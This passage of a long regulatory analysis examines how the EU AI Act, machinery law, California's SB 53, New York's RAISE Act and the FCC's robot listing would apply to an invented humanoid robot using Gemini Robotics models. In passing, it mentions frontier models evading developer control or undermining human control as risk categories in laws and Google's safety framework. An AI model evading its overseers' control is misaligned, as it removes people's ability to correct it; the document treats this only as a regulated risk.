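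Article 6(1b) would probably prevent a maker from relying on Article 6(1a) by calling the action model automation, since a malfunctioning action model can bring a box down on someone's hand. The European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May before the new law, give comparable examples. Software that times the closing of lift doors can injure a passenger even if its only purpose is to make the lift efficient. A system that aims agricultural chemicals can likewise injure people nearby if it fails to account for them.

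But whether software counts as a safety component also depends on the design of the whole machine. The European Commission considers software that improves a gas appliance's efficiency to be a safety component if the appliance's design means that a fault could start a fire or produce carbon monoxide. By the same logic, the maker of a small, light robot might show that no error by the action model could hurt anyone, because other devices limit the robot's force and speed. It is hard to see how the maker of a 70 kg walking robot could show this, because the robot might fall on someone.

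The reasoning model only produces text, but the rest of the robot acts on that text. The draft guidelines count late outputs and wrong classifications as possible failures, and they cover AI supplied as a remote service. A cloud model that detects the kneeling person two seconds too late could therefore qualify. The wording leaves some room for dispute, because the guidelines refer to failures that "could" endanger people and exclude purely theoretical dangers, while Article 6(1b) uses "would". A developer might argue that most planning errors are harmless, such as fetching the wrong cup.

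The reasoning model could also qualify by its intended purpose, if someone gives it a safety function. The provider (the company that puts the AI system on the market under its name) determines this purpose, and the draft guidelines treat instructions, technical documents and sales material as evidence of it. A robot maker that advertised Gemini Robotics ER 2's ability to stop for people in a brochure would be giving the model a safety function, and perhaps breaching Google DeepMind's ban on safety-critical use.

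Being a safety component makes an AI system high-risk only if machinery law also requires a third-party assessment. Under the AI Act, a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but the relevant entry in the Machinery Regulation covers only self-evolving systems that perform safety functions. The table applies both tests to the learned parts of the invented robot.

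| Learned system | Safety component under the AI Act? | Makes a notified body compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Action model | Yes, because a malfunction can injure someone | Probably not, because its purpose is not protective |
| Reasoning model | Probably | Only if the maker relies on it to protect people and it counts as self-evolving |
| Balance controller | Yes, because a malfunction can make the robot fall | Yes if it is part of the safe stop and frozen models count as self-evolving |
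| Camera system that detects people and stops the robot | Yes, by its intended purpose | Yes if frozen models count as self-evolving |

A humanoid with a laser scanner, a hand-written balance controller and a learned action model might therefore not be high-risk, even though the action model decides how its arms move. Treating the whole robot as an AI system that is itself machinery would not change this, because the third-party condition applies in that case too. The ordinary machinery requirements would still cover the robot, but the delegated acts would not, because they deal only with high-risk AI.

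The classification of the hypothetical robot, whose balance controller is learned, depends mostly on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is undefined. On a broad reading, the robot is high-risk and a notified body must assess it, whereas on a narrow reading its maker can assess it alone and the high-risk requirements don't apply.

If the home version is a household appliance under the radio equipment rules, the AI Act would apply directly to any high-risk system in it, because radio equipment is still in Section A. However, the robot would probably not be high-risk under Article 6(1). The radio equipment rules let the maker assess safety without a third party, and under the new Article 6(1c), third-party assessments that concern only other risks, such as radio interference, do not count.

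### When use alone makes the robot high-risk

An AI system can also be high-risk because of what people use it for. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), Annex III of the AI Act lists eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education and employment. These rules apply from 2 December 2027. If a provider concludes that its system falls in a listed area but poses no significant risk, it can document its reasons and register the system instead.

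A warehouse robot that only moves boxes beside workers falls outside the employment category. It would enter that category if its software assigned tasks based on how each person behaves, or scored staff from its camera recordings. An operator might want to add such functions later, since the cameras already record people at work. Providers can generally assess employment systems themselves, because biometrics is currently the only Annex III category for which the Act provides for assessment by a notified body.

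In the home, biometrics matter more. The category includes remote identification, sorting people by biometric characteristics, and emotion recognition. A companion robot that judged from a grandparent's face whether they were sad would probably count as emotion recognition. Checking the face of an adult who asks for a hot drink is less likely to fall into the category, because the Act treats confirming a claimed identity more leniently than identifying someone remotely.

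Even a safety feature might make a robot high-risk. A robot that must stop when a two-year-old enters the room has to distinguish children from adults, perhaps by body shape, and that could count as sorting people by age, a protected characteristic. A maker could argue that the robot is only detecting a small person. It would be strange for the law to discourage a safety feature for this reason, and clarification from the Commission would help.

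It is also unclear what happens when a robot is high-risk under both Article 6(1) and Annex III. Under the new law, the maker of a Section A product follows the assessment procedure in the product law, but there is no matching rule for Section B, where machinery now is. Under Article 2(2), "only" the short list of articles applies to AI systems classified as high-risk under Article 6(1). A maker could argue that this also exempts a robot's worker-management software from the Annex III rules.

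The better reading is probably that each function keeps its own classification. Otherwise, software that scores workers would face stricter rules on an office server than inside a robot. The literal reading would also exempt a high-risk warehouse robot from the Act's ban on most emotion recognition at work, while the ban would still apply to robots that are not high-risk. An assessor can reduce the problem by asking the maker to keep worker management and biometric functions in a separate system, with separate documents.

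### What the delegated acts have to include

The Commission has to carry most of the Act's technical requirements into machinery law through delegated acts. These must reflect the relevant parts of Chapter III, Section 2, which covers risk management, training data, technical documentation, event logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also reflect Article 17 on quality management, Article 19 on keeping logs, Article 72 on monitoring after sale and Article 73 on reporting serious incidents.

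Most of this is useful for a humanoid. Logs could show whether the reasoning model detected the kneeling person, and rules on training data could require evidence that the robot's cameras detect children as reliably as adults. Human oversight will need more adaptation because, unlike someone reviewing a loan decision, a person watching a robot fall has no time to overrule the software.

The duties of deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, are not on the list. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and tell workers before using it in the workplace. The delegated acts will add to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which deals with the design and construction of products, so duties on a warehouse operator would fit badly there. Quality management and incident reporting do not fit especially well either, but the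 law expressly requires their inclusion.

Other laws can fill part of the gap. The Machinery Regulation allows member states to set their own rules to protect people who use machines, as long as those rules do not require changes to the machine that conflict with the Regulation. Employers also have general duties under workplace safety law. But a warehouse company operating in five countries could face five different sets of rules on who must supervise the robot.

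Article 25, on cooperation between companies, is also missing, which may matter just as much for humanoids. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Without such an agreement, the maker of the invented robot might be unable to tell a notified body how its rented reasoning model behaves or when it last changed. The maker could negotiate access by contract, but a small robot company has little bargaining power against a large AI developer.

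The Commission has some freedom. It must ensure protection "consistent with" the AI Act, and might use that duty to require makers to hold evidence about the models they buy. It must also choose which requirements are "relevant". Since the acts will add health and safety requirements, protections against discrimination or surveillance could get less attention than they do in the AI Act.

### The objection and the case for one regime

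industriAll Europe, a federation of trade unions in manufacturing, mining and energy, objects to the move, and mentions humanoid robots in particular. It warns that taking machinery out of the automatic classification of high-risk AI could create inconsistencies and let some high-impact uses escape stricter oversight. Its concerns include surveillance of workers, control by algorithm, loss of skills and more intense work. It wants workers involved in both the design and the use of these systems.

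The objection is partly inaccurate. Machinery was never automatically high-risk, and the Article 6(1) test still applies after the move. The move changed how the requirements reach the maker. But industriAll is right to worry about workers. The omitted deployer duties are among the provisions that matter most to people who have to work beside the robot, and a law about machine design is not a natural place to deal with surveillance or the pace of work.

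The case for a single regime is mainly practical. In the recitals to the 2026 law, the European Parliament and Council cite possible overlaps between the two laws, the specific nature of machinery and the need for simpler rules. At the April 2025 meeting of the machinery expert group, Ireland had asked whether a maker would need one notified body for the machine and another for its AI. The Commission had no definite answer. According to EUROGIP, a maker will in principle no longer need separate assessments of the AI component and the complete machine, but the real effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

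A single assessment makes particular sense for humanoids because the most likely injuries involve the software and the body together. Two separate assessors could each approve their half and miss the danger, so one team should examine both. This argument is weak for managing workers, where the robot's body hardly matters. It would probably be best to keep the single assessment and have the Commission confirm that the Annex III rules still apply to worker management. Parliament and the Council could restore the deployer duties separately.

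### What applies between January 2027 and August 2028

For about 18 months, the Machinery Regulation will apply without the new requirements for high-risk AI. During that time, a robot's maker must still assess every risk, including those from planned software updates, and use a notified body where the regulation requires one. But the notified body will have to judge learned safety systems against general machinery requirements, with few standards to guide it.

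Makers may also have a reason to sell early. Under the AI Act's transitional rule, a maker that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new requirements apply can keep selling identical units without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design. This exemption may not help makers of humanoids. It covers only requirements in the AI Act, while those for machinery will come from the Machinery Regulation, so the delegated acts may need their own transitional rule. A maker that gives its robot new AI models every few months would also have trouble showing that the design had not changed.

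The Commission's guidelines on classification may settle some of the open questions in the table below. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the final version is due by the end of 2026, though it will not be binding.

| Date | Warehouse version | Home version |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies. A notified body is compulsory if the learned balance controller is a self-evolving system performing a safety function. | The same if it is machinery. If it is a household appliance, the radio equipment rules apply and the maker can assess safety itself. |
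| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's Annex III rules apply if the robot manages or scores workers. Their effect on machinery that is also high-risk under Article 6(1) is unsettled. | The Annex III rules apply if the robot recognises emotions or identifies people remotely. The same uncertainty exists if it is machinery. |
| Until 1 August 2028 | General machinery requirements cover the learned safety systems. The high-risk AI requirements for products do not apply yet, unless the Commission brings them in early. | The same if it is machinery. Otherwise, the safety requirements for radio equipment apply. |
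| 2 August 2028 | The delegated acts must apply by now. If the robot is high-risk, it has to meet the AI requirements through machinery law. | The same if it is machinery. If it is a household appliance, the AI Act's product rules apply directly, but the robot is probably not high-risk under them. |

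## Deciding whether duties on frontier models reach the robot

The developers of the robot's models may have legal duties of their own, however the law classifies the robot. Whether they do depends mainly on how much computation they used in training. This measure is useful to lawmakers who want to act early, because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. It works less well for humanoids because the action model, which controls movements such as swinging a heavy box, is usually too small to count. The reasoning model may be large enough, but it doesn't directly control the robot's movements.

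### What the laws require, and of which models

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that treat a model as general-purpose AI if its training computation exceeded 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, explains that this test is only indicative. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and other models can still qualify if they competently handle a wide enough range of tasks.

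The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Systemic risk is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on them. It includes harm to public health and safety. A developer can contest the presumption, and the threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

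California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one where a frontier model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

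New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. Both use the same computation threshold and much the same definition of catastrophe, but New York's allows less time to report an incident.

| Rules | Models covered | Main duties on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Over 10²³ operations, with language, image or video output (indicative) | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content |
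| EU, systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ operations (presumption) | All of the above, plus notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, reports of critical safety incidents |
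| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations, aimed at developers of the same size | Similar to California's |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies published safety frameworks as the point on which regulators are starting to agree. In such a framework, a developer explains which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

A box that crushes one person's hand falls far short of these definitions of severe harm. One provision of SB 53 comes closer to covering such an accident. It requires a developer to report a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, and a single injury is enough. But a reasoning model that overlooks a kneeling worker has made a mistake while following instructions, which would be hard to call a loss of control.

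### Counting the operations for an action model

Engineers estimate training computation with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Engineers divide the training data into tokens, which are small pieces such as parts of words, patches of an image or short movements. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more per parameter.

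Suppose the invented robot's action model has 7 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 1 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 4.2 × 10²²

This is less than half of the EU's lowest threshold, about 1/240 of its systemic-risk threshold and about 1/2,400 of California's and New York's thresholds. The developer would need to train the model on 2.4 trillion tokens to reach 10²³ and about 2,400 trillion to reach 10²⁶. The formula is rough, but no plausible error in it would close the larger gaps. The gap to 10²³ is much smaller, and Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidelines had set that threshold at 10²², which this model would have exceeded.

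Even a larger action model would probably fail the other half of the EU test, because it outputs movements instead of language, images or video. Its developer would then have to consider whether the model is general enough to count anyway. Google DeepMind describes On-Device 2 as a general base for a variety of tasks on two-armed robots, and a regulator could argue that folding, sorting and pouring are distinct tasks. But the Commission treats language as a strong sign of generality because of its role in reasoning and storing knowledge, and a model that can only move arms cannot answer a question or write a program.

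The recitals of the AI Act support the opposite conclusion. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, they suggest that a model counts as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts). The 7-billion-parameter model meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on how it was trained, since engineers often train action models to copy human demonstrations, which may not count as self-supervision.

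Whether the action model counts as general-purpose makes little difference to the person beside the robot. If it did, its developer would have to write documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The documentation could help the robot's maker, but none of these duties requires anyone to check how often the robot drops a box.

### When the action model starts from a larger one

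Developers often start an action model from an existing language-and-vision model, as Google did when it built On-Device 2 on Gemma. Suppose the invented robot's maker starts from a 7-billion-parameter model that another company trained on 15 trillion tokens. That training took 6.3 × 10²³ operations, and the model writes text, so it is a general-purpose AI model. The maker then trains it on a trillion tokens of robot data, using 4.2 × 10²² operations.

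Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Here that threshold is 2.1 × 10²³ floating-point operations. The maker used about 7% of the original computation, so it is not the provider of a new model.

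The answer changes if the maker does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it. Freshfields says the threshold for a model without systemic risk is then a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², which the maker's training run exceeds. Whether the same work makes the company a provider can therefore depend on what it knows about its supplier's model. Makers could lack the original figure fairly often, since IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the big AI laboratories usually keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons. If the original model poses systemic risk, the fallback threshold is a third of 10²⁵, roughly 80 times what the maker used.

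Becoming a provider would not be very burdensome. CMS explains that the duties cover only the modification, so the provider would, for example, add the new data sources and training methods to the original documentation.

The threshold of one third of the original computation is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Retraining with 7% of that computation enabled a model that could only describe a kitchen to control a robot reaching across one. Because the threshold is only indicative, a regulator could still call this a significant change in capabilities. But the retraining may also have removed the model's ability to hold a conversation, and it would be strange to treat it as a new general-purpose model because it had become narrower. Machinery law is better suited to addressing the physical abilities it gained.

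Other rules apply when a developer adapts its own model. According to Freshfields, the Commission treats a model as one model throughout its development and use, unless another actor significantly modifies it. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google built from its own Gemini 3.5 Flash, would then carry whatever duties apply to Flash. A literal reading would also give On-Device 2 the same duties as Gemma, even though On-Device 2 produces no text. The Commission may not have intended that result.

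California counts fine-tuning towards a model's total training compute, but its duties apply only to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. The law therefore does not cover a robot company that adapts a rented frontier model.

Importing is the riskiest case for a small maker. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU market, a company that nevertheless sells a product containing the model in the EU takes on the role of the model's provider. A robot maker could therefore acquire systemic-risk duties for a model it did not train and cannot inspect, so an assessor of an imported humanoid should read the model's licence early.

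### Capable models below the threshold

The reasoning model may also fall outside California's SB 53. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. A robot could therefore use one of the most capable planners available without SB 53 requiring a report on that model.

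IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, thinks a 10²⁶ threshold would probably miss capable models if regulators relied on it alone. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. It expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors, which gives the recommendation some credibility.

Lowering the threshold would help cover the reasoning model but not the action model, which is still 240 times too small. A threshold low enough to cover the action model would also cover many modest language models that nobody considers dangerous.

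Other general measures of capability have the same problem. Kaplan discusses limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before the later stages of training. Regulators may learn a good deal about a future chatbot from that measure, but almost nothing about whether a robot will squeeze a child's fingers.

### What a robot maker inherits from Gemini Robotics ER 2

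Suppose the invented robot uses Gemini Robotics ER 2 for planning. Its maker would start with Google's published evidence, much of which concerns a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the ER 2 model card, Google DeepMind refers readers to the Flash card for the architecture, the processing of training data, the known limitations and most of the acceptable uses. This is reasonable because ER 2 is built from Flash, but Flash is a general model, and its typical customer does not use it to control a robot.

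| Evidence from Google | What it helps to show | What the maker still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| ER 2 complies with Google's content policies about as well as Flash | The robot is unlikely to produce certain kinds of harmful text | Harmless text does not lead to a harmful movement |
| The known limitations of Flash | Which general weaknesses to expect | How often they matter with this robot's cameras, tasks and network delay |
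| Any severe-risk tests of Flash | How much the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks | The risk of falls, trapped fingers and dropped loads |
| Collision rates and motion quality for On-Device 2 on particular robots | Which quantities are worth measuring | The same measurements on a walking humanoid |

The action model's results on one robot body are an especially poor guide to its performance on another. Google trained On-Device 2 on two types of robot that were new to the model. With the most training data per task, it succeeded 75.6% of the time on one and 53.3% on the other. Google DeepMind also lists controlling robots with many joints as a known limitation, which is serious for a humanoid. ER 2 makes gains on tests of physical safety judgement, but those tests need their own assessment.

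ER 2's terms further restrict the maker by requiring discretion before any production, commercial or public use and by banning safety-critical work. Read literally, the ban would keep ER 2 out of a 70 kg robot that works near people. On a narrower reading, the maker may use ER 2 for planning as long as no one's safety depends on it.

The narrower reading matches good engineering, because a separate safety-rated stop should work even if the planner is completely wrong. But Google may not share that reading, and it could withdraw access from a customer it thought had broken the terms. An assessor should ask the maker for written confirmation from Google that the intended use is allowed. Without it, the safety case depends on a component whose supplier may have prohibited the use.

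### Whether the supplier has to share what it knows

Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier, which seems the obvious remedy for missing evidence. Under the July 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council, breaches of this duty can be fined. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

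The duty probably does not apply to machinery, because Article 25 is not among the provisions that still apply directly or those that the delegated acts must carry over. If the robot is not high-risk, Article 25(4) never applied to it.

Article 25(4) could still apply to part of the robot. If the warehouse operator uses the robot's software to score workers, that use makes the function high-risk, and its provider could invoke the article from December 2027. This depends on how the two classifications interact, which is unsettled. Oddly, the maker could then demand information about how the model scores workers but not about how it detects them.

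The maker has some other ways to get information. The AI Act's documentation requirements, which the delegated acts must reflect, cover the use of pre-trained systems from third parties, so a maker could show its supplier that it cannot complete its documentation without help. However, the duty to document falls on the maker alone, and a supplier that refuses to help breaks no rule.

The duties on general-purpose models are more useful because they bind the supplier directly and do not depend on the robot's classification. CMS explains that a provider must keep its technical information up to date and tell companies building on the model about its capabilities and limitations. But the AI Act imposes this duty partly to help those companies comply with the Act, and the robot maker's main obligations will be in machinery law. A supplier could therefore argue that a file written for chatbot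 companies is enough. A maker that chooses an open model may get even less information, because free and open-source models without systemic risk can be exempt from key documentation duties, according to Freshfields. However, the maker can run an open model itself and decide when it changes.

The robot maker must then rely on its contract with the model supplier. It should ask for advance notice of model changes, the option to stay on a tested version, figures for delays and outages, and permission for an assessor to test the model directly. If the supplier refuses all of these, the assessor should treat the reasoning model as an unknown component and assume it contributes nothing to safety. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot with a good safety-rated stop. In a home, where many dangers come from bad judgement rather than force, it is hard to see how the safety case could succeed.

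### How Google's severe-risk tests compare with physical harm

A published safety framework shows what frontier testing covers in practice. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has four risk domains:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats:** whether the model helps people with low to medium resources cause severe harm.
- **Cyber:** whether it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe harm.
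- **Harmful manipulation:** whether it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.
- **Machine learning research and misalignment:** whether it greatly speeds up AI development, or could undermine human control.

For each domain, Google sets critical capability levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protective measures. It uses early-warning tests to estimate how close a model is to each level. If a model reaches one of these levels, Google requires a safety case before general release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models focuses on nearly the same dangers, but includes loss of control instead of AI research.

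Accidental physical injury is not one of the risk domains in Google's framework. A model that reaches none of the framework's levels counts as an acceptable risk for deployment, so a planner that regularly sends a robot towards toddlers could pass. Google limits the framework to severe risks from highly capable models and supplements it with other safety practices, so this omission is not a flaw. But a robot maker would be wrong to present a pass as evidence that its product is safe.

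The same limit applies to updates. When Google changes a model, it repeats the full assessment only if the model has gained meaningful capabilities that could undermine the case for accepting its risks. A new version that plans kitchen work differently would probably not trigger a full reassessment, even though the robot's maker might have to repeat months of tests.

Some of the method would carry over well. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels so that a model does not reach a critical level unnoticed between assessments. A robot maker could use near misses the same way, investigating if a robot begins to stop closer to people than it used to, before it hits anyone.

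Google DeepMind may judge the added risk of a release to be low if similarly capable models with few protections are already public, but this allowance should not carry over to robots. It makes some sense for information about weapons, which a determined person could get from the other model. It doesn't make sense for a robot in someone's home, because if the robot falls on a child, the injury is just as bad whether or not other dangerous robots exist.

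### Whether a body changes the assessment of severe risks

One reason to test frontier models with a robot attached is that the robot could do physical work that a text model leaves to people. A model can explain a laboratory procedure, but someone still needs the skill to carry it out. A capable robot could supply some of that skill, or do the work for someone who doesn't want to involve an accomplice. Google's method supports such tests, since its evaluations are meant to cover the systems people are likely to build with a model, and people are already building robots with these models.

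The other reason for concern is that robots sharing a cloud planner could fail in thousands of buildings on the same afternoon, unlike a factory machine with a worn part. If a faulty update reached 10,000 robots and one in 200 seriously injured someone, about 50 people would be hurt, which is roughly California's figure.

Current robots, however, would be little help in an attack. They are slow at delicate work, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in fewer than a quarter of its simulated arm tasks. An attacker would find human labor cheaper and better. There are also still few humanoids, and people can usually cut the power to one, whereas they can't shut off a stolen copy of a model. Most physical injuries already fall under product law, and a frontier-testing team that spent its time on accidents such as dropped boxes would have less time to assess biological weapons risks.

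Neither law clearly covers the faulty update. SB 53 probably would not apply despite the number of injuries, because thousands of separate accidents may not count as a "single incident" and an accident is not normally an assault. The EU's definition of systemic risk fits better, since it covers harm that spreads through many products. But the risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a clumsy planning error is hardly specific to them.

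For now, giving a model a robot body seems to change severe-risk assessments only a little. Once robots can do laboratory work reliably, model developers should repeat their weapons tests with the model connected to a robot. They could check whether robots can do this work each time they release a model. The danger from shared software is more immediate, but it depends on how many robots one update or intruder can reach at once. The robot's maker knows that number and the model's developer may not, so the maker should limit it.

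### What the bills in the US Congress would change

Three bills before Congress would go further than the state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, but an earlier federal draft included a three-year ban on state rules for AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

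None of the main provisions Hashim and colleagues describe is specific to robots, so any effects on robots would come through the reasoning model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would change the least, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version from July scaled its requirements to the developer's size and focused on the largest companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If the revised bill keeps that approach, a start-up training its own action model would probably be exempt.

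Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A robot maker might wait longer for a new model to plan its robots' actions, but it would know that someone outside the developer had examined the model. The approval would still be weak evidence about the robot unless the evaluators tested the model's control of machines.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, could matter more. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, mentions safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties. Hashim and colleagues add that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Those evaluators could notice early if a general model became good at controlling robots.

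The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A worker whose hand the robot crushed might then have a claim against the reasoning model's developer as well as the robot's maker. To succeed, the worker would have to show that the reasoning model took the action. If that model gave the correct instruction, "put the box on the bottom shelf", and the action model moved too soon, its developer could reasonably deny responsibility. Logs from each layer would therefore be important evidence of which model caused the injury. The action model's developer might escape this liability if the law covers only frontier models.

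Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. A halt that would give a chatbot user an error message could leave a humanoid without its planner while it is carrying a box down stairs. An assessor should therefore already be asking the maker to demonstrate what the robot does when its cloud model becomes unavailable without warning.

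## Checking what the United States and China require

None of those bills is law yet, so a humanoid sold in the United States falls under general rules on products and workplaces. No federal agency has to test how the robot behaves before it goes on sale. Most makers need only one federal approval, from the communications regulator, and since July 2026 that approval has depended on where the maker builds the robot. China is writing rules specifically for humanoids, but so far it has published mostly voluntary standards and plans for compulsory ones.

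### Who can act on a robot in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the main federal body for workplace safety, and its rules bind employers, not robot makers. Employers must keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, so OSHA could act against a warehouse whose robot brought a box down on someone's hand. It would usually do so after an injury, a complaint or an inspection.

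OSHA recognises private laboratories that test and approve certain kinds of workplace equipment, but it does not approve robots itself. Agility Robotics, the Oregon company that makes the humanoid Digit, reports in *Safeguarding America’s Humanoid Future* that one of these laboratories has approved the robot. An assessor should ask which standard the laboratory used, because an approval for electrical safety, for example, would be weak evidence of what the robot does when someone kneels beside it.

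The main US regulator for robots in the home is the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). It can seek a recall of a dangerous product, but a maker does not need its approval to start selling a home robot. In the opinion article *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, Ingold (2026) points out that the CPSC's approach suits products that change little after leaving the factory. The agency has acknowledged in its own reporting that products with AI can learn from their owners after purchase. As of March, it had not finalised a mandatory standard for AI-enabled consumer robots.

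The home version of the hypothetical robot therefore gets a lighter check than the warehouse version, as it might in Europe. A warehouse has an employer with legal duties, and a large operator can insist on an independent assessment before it signs a contract, but a family has neither protection.

State law fills little of the gap. The frontier AI laws in California and New York concern model developers. Ingold counts at least 15 state privacy frameworks that a company selling nationwide must follow, none designed for a machine that continuously films and maps a home.

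### The FCC's list of foreign-made robots

Most electronic devices need an equipment authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. The authorisation normally covers radio signals, and a humanoid needs one because it has a wireless connection. On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, a register of communications equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. Equipment on the list cannot receive an authorisation, so new foreign-made models cannot enter the American market.

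It does not affect robots that people already own, and shops can keep selling models that the FCC authorised earlier. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), federal agencies can still buy and use listed robots.

According to the law firm Cooley (2026), a machine is an advanced robotic device if it meets four conditions. It must move on the ground, operate at a distance from a human operator, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) including any docking station. It must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software, on board or remote, that controls functions such as navigation or data collection. The definition excludes road vehicles, drones, medical devices and fixed robots, among others.

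Both versions of the invented robot meet all four conditions, but so do many much simpler machines. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) says the FCC has confirmed that robot vacuums and lawn mowers count if they fit the definition. Later guidance extends the definition to some automated vehicles that carry goods around warehouses, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*. A robot arm bolted to the floor is outside the definition even if it runs the same action model as a humanoid.

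A robot manufactured in the United States can still count as "foreign-produced." According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a robot is foreign unless it passes the domestic-content test in federal purchasing rules. To pass, it must be manufactured in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of the cost of all its components. The threshold rises to 75% for items delivered from 2029.

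Suppose the components of the invented robot cost $20,000 and American suppliers provide $14,000 worth, or 70%. If the maker builds it in Ohio, the robot counts as domestic in 2028, but a new model with the same parts would be foreign in 2029. If the maker moves final assembly to Mexico, the robot counts as foreign immediately. At least one part of the test is unclear. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes off-the-shelf commercial products as a second way to qualify as domestic, while Sidley mentions only the test of manufacture and cost. A maker just below the threshold would need legal advice on that point.

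### Why the listing tests origin and not behaviour

The FCC had to make the listing to put into effect a national security determination by a group of executive agencies. In the determination, as the FCC quotes it, the agencies warn that hostile actors could use robots to watch Americans or could "remotely commandeer the robots". They also warn against depending on foreign suppliers. In response, they based the restriction on where robots are produced, not on particular companies or faults. Morrison Foerster describes the ban as neutral between countries on its face but widely understood to target China.

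Origin is a sensible measure of dependence on foreign factories but a cruder measure of the risk of hijacking. A foreign government may find it easier to pressure a maker within its borders, but a careless American company can also leave a robot open to intruders. The definition mentions the weights, or parameters, of AI models, yet Sidley concludes that "coverage turns entirely on hardware provenance". The listing would therefore cover a German-built humanoid running an American model but not an American-built one running a Chinese action model. It provides no evidence about the risk of falls or crushed hands.

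A foreign maker can apply for an exemption, called a Conditional Approval, which only the Department of War can grant for robots. Cooley says the application calls for details of ownership and management, a bill of materials with the country of origin of every component, and a dated plan for moving production to the United States. The company then has to report progress every quarter. Sidley adds that applicants disclose where the robot's design and onboard software come from, and that they have to apply by 1 January 2028. Neither law firm mentions any test of how the robot behaves, although the agencies have the power to keep a dangerous robot out. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports a waiver for Intel's foreign-made factory robots.

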